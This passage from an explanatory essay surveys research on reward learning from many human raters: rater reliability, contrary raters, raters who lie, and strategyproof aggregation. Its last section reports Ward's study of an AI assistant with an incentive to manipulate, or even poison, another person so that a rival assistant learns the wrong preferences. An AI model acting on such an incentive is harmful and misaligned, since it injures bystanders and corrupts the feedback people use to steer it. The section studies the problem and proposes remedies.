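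*How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) studies how many comparisons each person must make before a platform can rank AI models by their average utility to users. It notes that platforms may struggle to get repeated comparisons from one person, and that one person's choices may be useless for predicting another's.

If people's tastes share a common structure, each person can provide far fewer comparisons. *Preference Completion* (2015) assumes that everyone's scores are combinations of the same underlying patterns. With 1,000 users, 1,000 items and five patterns, each user needs to make on the order of 10 comparisons, ignoring logarithmic factors. Studying each user separately would require about 5,000 per user.

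Reward models still had difficulty predicting individual preferences in April 2026. The best model in *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), Gemini-3-Flash, was less than 76% accurate in every domain, although near-perfect accuracy was possible. Larger models weren't reliably better.

### Judging raters by their agreement

Rater identifiers also let an analyst estimate how reliable each rater is from how often raters agree, without knowing any correct answers. Suppose three raters are right 90%, 80% and 60% of the time, their errors are independent, and each of the two options is correct equally often. The first two raters agree on 74% of pairs, the first and third on 58%, and the second and third on 56%.

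If we code the choices as +1 and −1, the covariance between two raters is twice their agreement rate minus 1, which gives 0.48, 0.16 and 0.12. Each covariance is also the product of the two raters' scores, where a rater's score is twice their accuracy minus 1. The square of the first rater's score is 0.48 × 0.16 / 0.12 = 0.64, so the score is 0.8 and the rater's accuracy is 90%.

*Crowd-PrefRL* (Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern, 2024) applies this idea to larger crowds. The method calculates the covariance between every pair of raters and uses the leading eigenvector of the resulting matrix to weight each rater. It then replaces the crowd's labels with a weighted vote and trains a reward model on the result.

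Chhan and colleagues simulated raters whose error rates were mostly 15% to 40%, similar to the range in an earlier study of people. Across 100 random crowds each of 7, 11 and 15 raters, the weighted vote was more accurate than a simple majority in about 90% of cases, usually by up to 4 percentage points. It also beat the best individual rater in nearly all cases. The researchers then trained three simulated robots using a crowd they had chosen because weighting improved its accuracy by about 4 points. All three robots did better with the weighted vote, and two performed nearly as well as robots trained on correct labels.

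They also tested whether the method could find a minority with a different goal. Of 15 raters, 11 wanted a hopping robot to move forward fast and four wanted it to jump high. When the raters judged an early version of the robot, which often did one at the expense of the other, the two groups' weights fell on either side of roughly zero. With 150 raters, 40 of whom wanted height, an automatic clustering method found two groups. Labels calculated separately for each group had error rates of about 1% for the minority and 0% for the majority.

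When the raters judged a later version of the robot, their judgements no longer split into groups. The robot's best attempts were both fast and high, so everyone preferred the same ones. Comparisons can reveal a minority only if some of them force a choice between speed and height.

All these raters were simulated, and every rater judged every pair. Chhan and colleagues point out that public datasets typically don't include both rater identifiers and several people's judgements of the same pair.

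### Contrary raters and random ones

A rater who is wrong 90% of the time is as informative as one who is right 90% of the time, provided the analyst knows to reverse the labels. A rater who picks at random is no help at all. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, use this in a method that gives each rater k a trust value α_k:

P(rater k prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α_k × (R(A) − R(B))))

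The method assumes that all the raters share a reward function, R. The trust value is positive for a reliable rater, near zero for a random one and negative for a contrary one. The method learns R and the trust values together, and raters don't need to judge the same pairs.

In one test, five simulated raters made 500 comparisons to train a walking robot. With two reliable raters, two random raters and one contrary rater, the robot scored 533. When a third random rater replaced the contrary one, it scored 263. A contrary rater was more useful than a random one in three of four such tests, but the advantage was gone by 3,000 comparisons. Consistency also matters, because the method learned to largely ignore a rater who reversed only some of the labels.

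Changing the sign of R and of every trust value leaves all the predictions the same. This is the same ambiguity as with Nadia, who might want the bell to ring or might be planning perversely. Hosseini and colleagues resolve it by starting with equal trust in everyone and a reward of zero everywhere, so the first step of training works like a vote. The table shows how often the method found the correct sign in 200 simulated runs.

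| Raters | Reward starts at zero | Reward starts at large random values |
|---|---|---|
| Three reliable, one random | 100% | 18% |
| Three reliable, one contrary | 100% | 36% |
| One reliable, three contrary | 0% | 62.5% |

With ten raters, the version that starts at zero was right about 99% of the time when reliable raters outnumbered contrary ones, and performed close to chance when the two groups were the same size. The majority therefore decides which sign counts as correct. A few comparisons with known answers could settle the sign independently of the majority, and Hosseini and colleagues suggest looking for such outside evidence.

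They also warn against reversing the labels of people who hold a legitimate minority view. Crowd-PrefRL carries the same risk. The raters who wanted the robot to jump had mostly negative weights, so its weighted vote would treat their choice of one behaviour as a vote for the other. One way to tell such raters from contrary ones would be to include pairs in which one behaviour is better in every respect, since only contrary raters would still disagree with the majority.

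Removing raters who seem unreliable can also change the result. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that people often answer without having a real opinion, especially about values. In two RLHF datasets, excluding the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. It also moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. They also found that the inconsistency skewed in particular directions, so more data would not average it out.

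### Shared values, different priorities

Analysts could also ask raters why they prefer one option. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026) assumes that people mostly agree on what values such as safety mean but disagree about how important each one is. For each pair of trajectories, an agent says which is better by each value and which it prefers overall.

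The method learns one reward function for each value, and all the agents share these functions. It then sorts the agents into groups, each with its own weights for adding up the rewards, by alternating between sorting and fitting as in the stork study. While training a policy for each group, it collects judgements of the behaviours those policies produce.

One test used 15 simulated firefighters, who as a group weighted following professional standards and saving lives at any cost in five different ways. The method usually found four groups and predicted 97% of the agents' overall preferences in new comparisons, against 92% for an earlier method. In a driving task, 28 agents weighted reaching the destination, safety and comfort in 14 different ways. The method found four to six groups and predicted 91% of preferences, against 89% for the earlier method. It was also better at learning what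 the values meant. For safety, it reproduced 88% of the agents' judgements, against 75%.

The extra questions could help resolve a dispute like Mei and Jonas's over the lawn. If both agreed the dirt path was worse for the carpets and the lawn route was worse for the grass, their different choices would reflect different priorities. If Jonas said the lawn route was better for the grass, he might have misread the map. The simulated agents all gave the values the same meaning, so the experiments don't show how well the method would work with people who disagree about what counts as safe.

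### Raters who misreport

Raters who want to influence a chatbot may not answer honestly. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that the Borda count rewards some kinds of lying. In the colour example, two of the three people who like blue best could pretend to prefer green to red. Red would then win five comparisons instead of seven, and blue would come first with six.

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, show that methods designed to combine different raters' preferences can also be manipulated by raters who misreport what they want. Suppose one rater cares only about how funny an answer is and another only about how accurate it is. Answer A scores 0.5 on both, while answer B scores 0.75 for humour and 0 for accuracy. If both raters are honest, A wins by 1 to 0.75 on total score. But if the first rater pretends to dislike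 accuracy as much as the second likes it, the accuracy scores cancel out and B wins. The first rater gains 0.25 and the second loses 0.5. In the worst case, a single dishonest rater can make the resulting policy almost arbitrarily bad.

A method is strategyproof if each rater does best by being honest, whatever the others do. Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that with k raters, the average benefit from such a method can be as low as 1/k of the best possible, or a tenth with ten raters. This follows from a classic voting theorem, under which a strategyproof rule must either let one person decide or choose between only two fixed options.

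The proposed compromise is to estimate each rater's weights separately and take the median for each feature. Suppose five raters give brevity weights of −1, 0, 0.2, 0.5 and 1. If the last rater exaggerates and reports 5, the average rises from 0.14 to 0.94, but the median stays at 0.2. The method also optimizes for the worst case within the range of statistical error. It is approximately strategyproof if the system can adjust each feature independently of the others, and a rater's possible gain from lying shrinks as that rater provides more data.

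Kleine Buening and colleagues also proved that the policy approaches the best one as the numbers of raters and comparisons increase. The proof relies on the median being close to the average, which it isn't always. When 60% of raters gain 1 and 40% lose 10, the median is +1, so the method would choose the same harmful answer as the Borda count. The method also requires a record of which rater made each comparison.

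### When lying has a cost

People who teach a machine by doing the task themselves bear the consequences of their own actions. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (2020) studies a robot that watches several people act and then tries to maximise the sum of their rewards. It shows that when the demonstrations matter little compared with what the robot does later, the same kind of voting theorem applies and people may have reason to mislead the robot.

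In one experiment, two simulated people each gave a single demonstration on a small grid, and the robot applied maximum entropy IRL to both demonstrations together. The second person cared about the first two of three features. When the first person cared about only one of those two, the second did best by acting naturally. But when the first person cared only about the third feature, the second did better by taking a less rewarding route that moved the robot's estimate in the direction the second person wanted.

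The more demonstrations a person gives, the more they lose by lying in all of them. Suppose a person values the best option at 1 and the next best at 0.8, and the robot will act once. Each dishonest demonstration loses them at least 0.2, while influencing the robot can gain them at most 1, so with more than five demonstrations, lying every time leaves them worse off. Even when the robot acts as often as each person does, demonstrations are somewhat less open to manipulation than announcements. With three people, three options and a simple vote, one-ninth of all possible combinations of preferences are open to manipulation if people announce their choices but not if they demonstrate them.

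Chatbot raters have little of this protection, since they lose nothing at the time by choosing the worse answer, and the chatbot may go on to answer millions of questions. Honest demonstrations also have a drawback, because a person who always takes the best option doesn't reveal how they rank the others. The paper proposes that the robot refuse to carry out an action the same person has already chosen, so that people also reveal their second and third choices.

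### When another AI system influences the rater

Other machines may also have a reason to interfere with a rater. Ward (2022), in *On Agent Incentives to Manipulate Human Feedback in Multi-Agent Reward Learning Scenarios*, imagines two people in a pandemic who want different mixes of two vaccines. Each has an AI assistant that learns which mix to make from that person's requests. If the first assistant can poison the second person, it can stop the second assistant from learning what that person wants. It has an incentive to do so if the second assistant would then make a mix that suits the first person better.

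Ward proved that if a manipulator can make someone behave in any way, and chooses that behaviour without regard to what the person wants, the behaviour contains no information about the person's reward function. Some information may remain if the observer knows how the manipulator's choice depends on the person's preferences. Ward adds that the problem arises even without manipulation if the observer can't rule it out. This is true if the observer needs certainty, but if manipulation is known to be rare, a person's choices are still good evidence, just as Ruth's file was still informative when one evening in ten was really Omar's.

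As a remedy, Ward suggests designing each assistant to assume that all people have similar reward functions. The other person's free choices would then help the assistant learn what its own person wants, giving it a reason to leave the other person alone. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objected in a comment that this would be temporary at best, because an assistant that had learned all it could would no longer need the information. Ward agreed that this was a problem and that the assumption might be false. If the two people want different vaccines, an assistant that makes the assumption will also learn the wrong thing from watching the other person.
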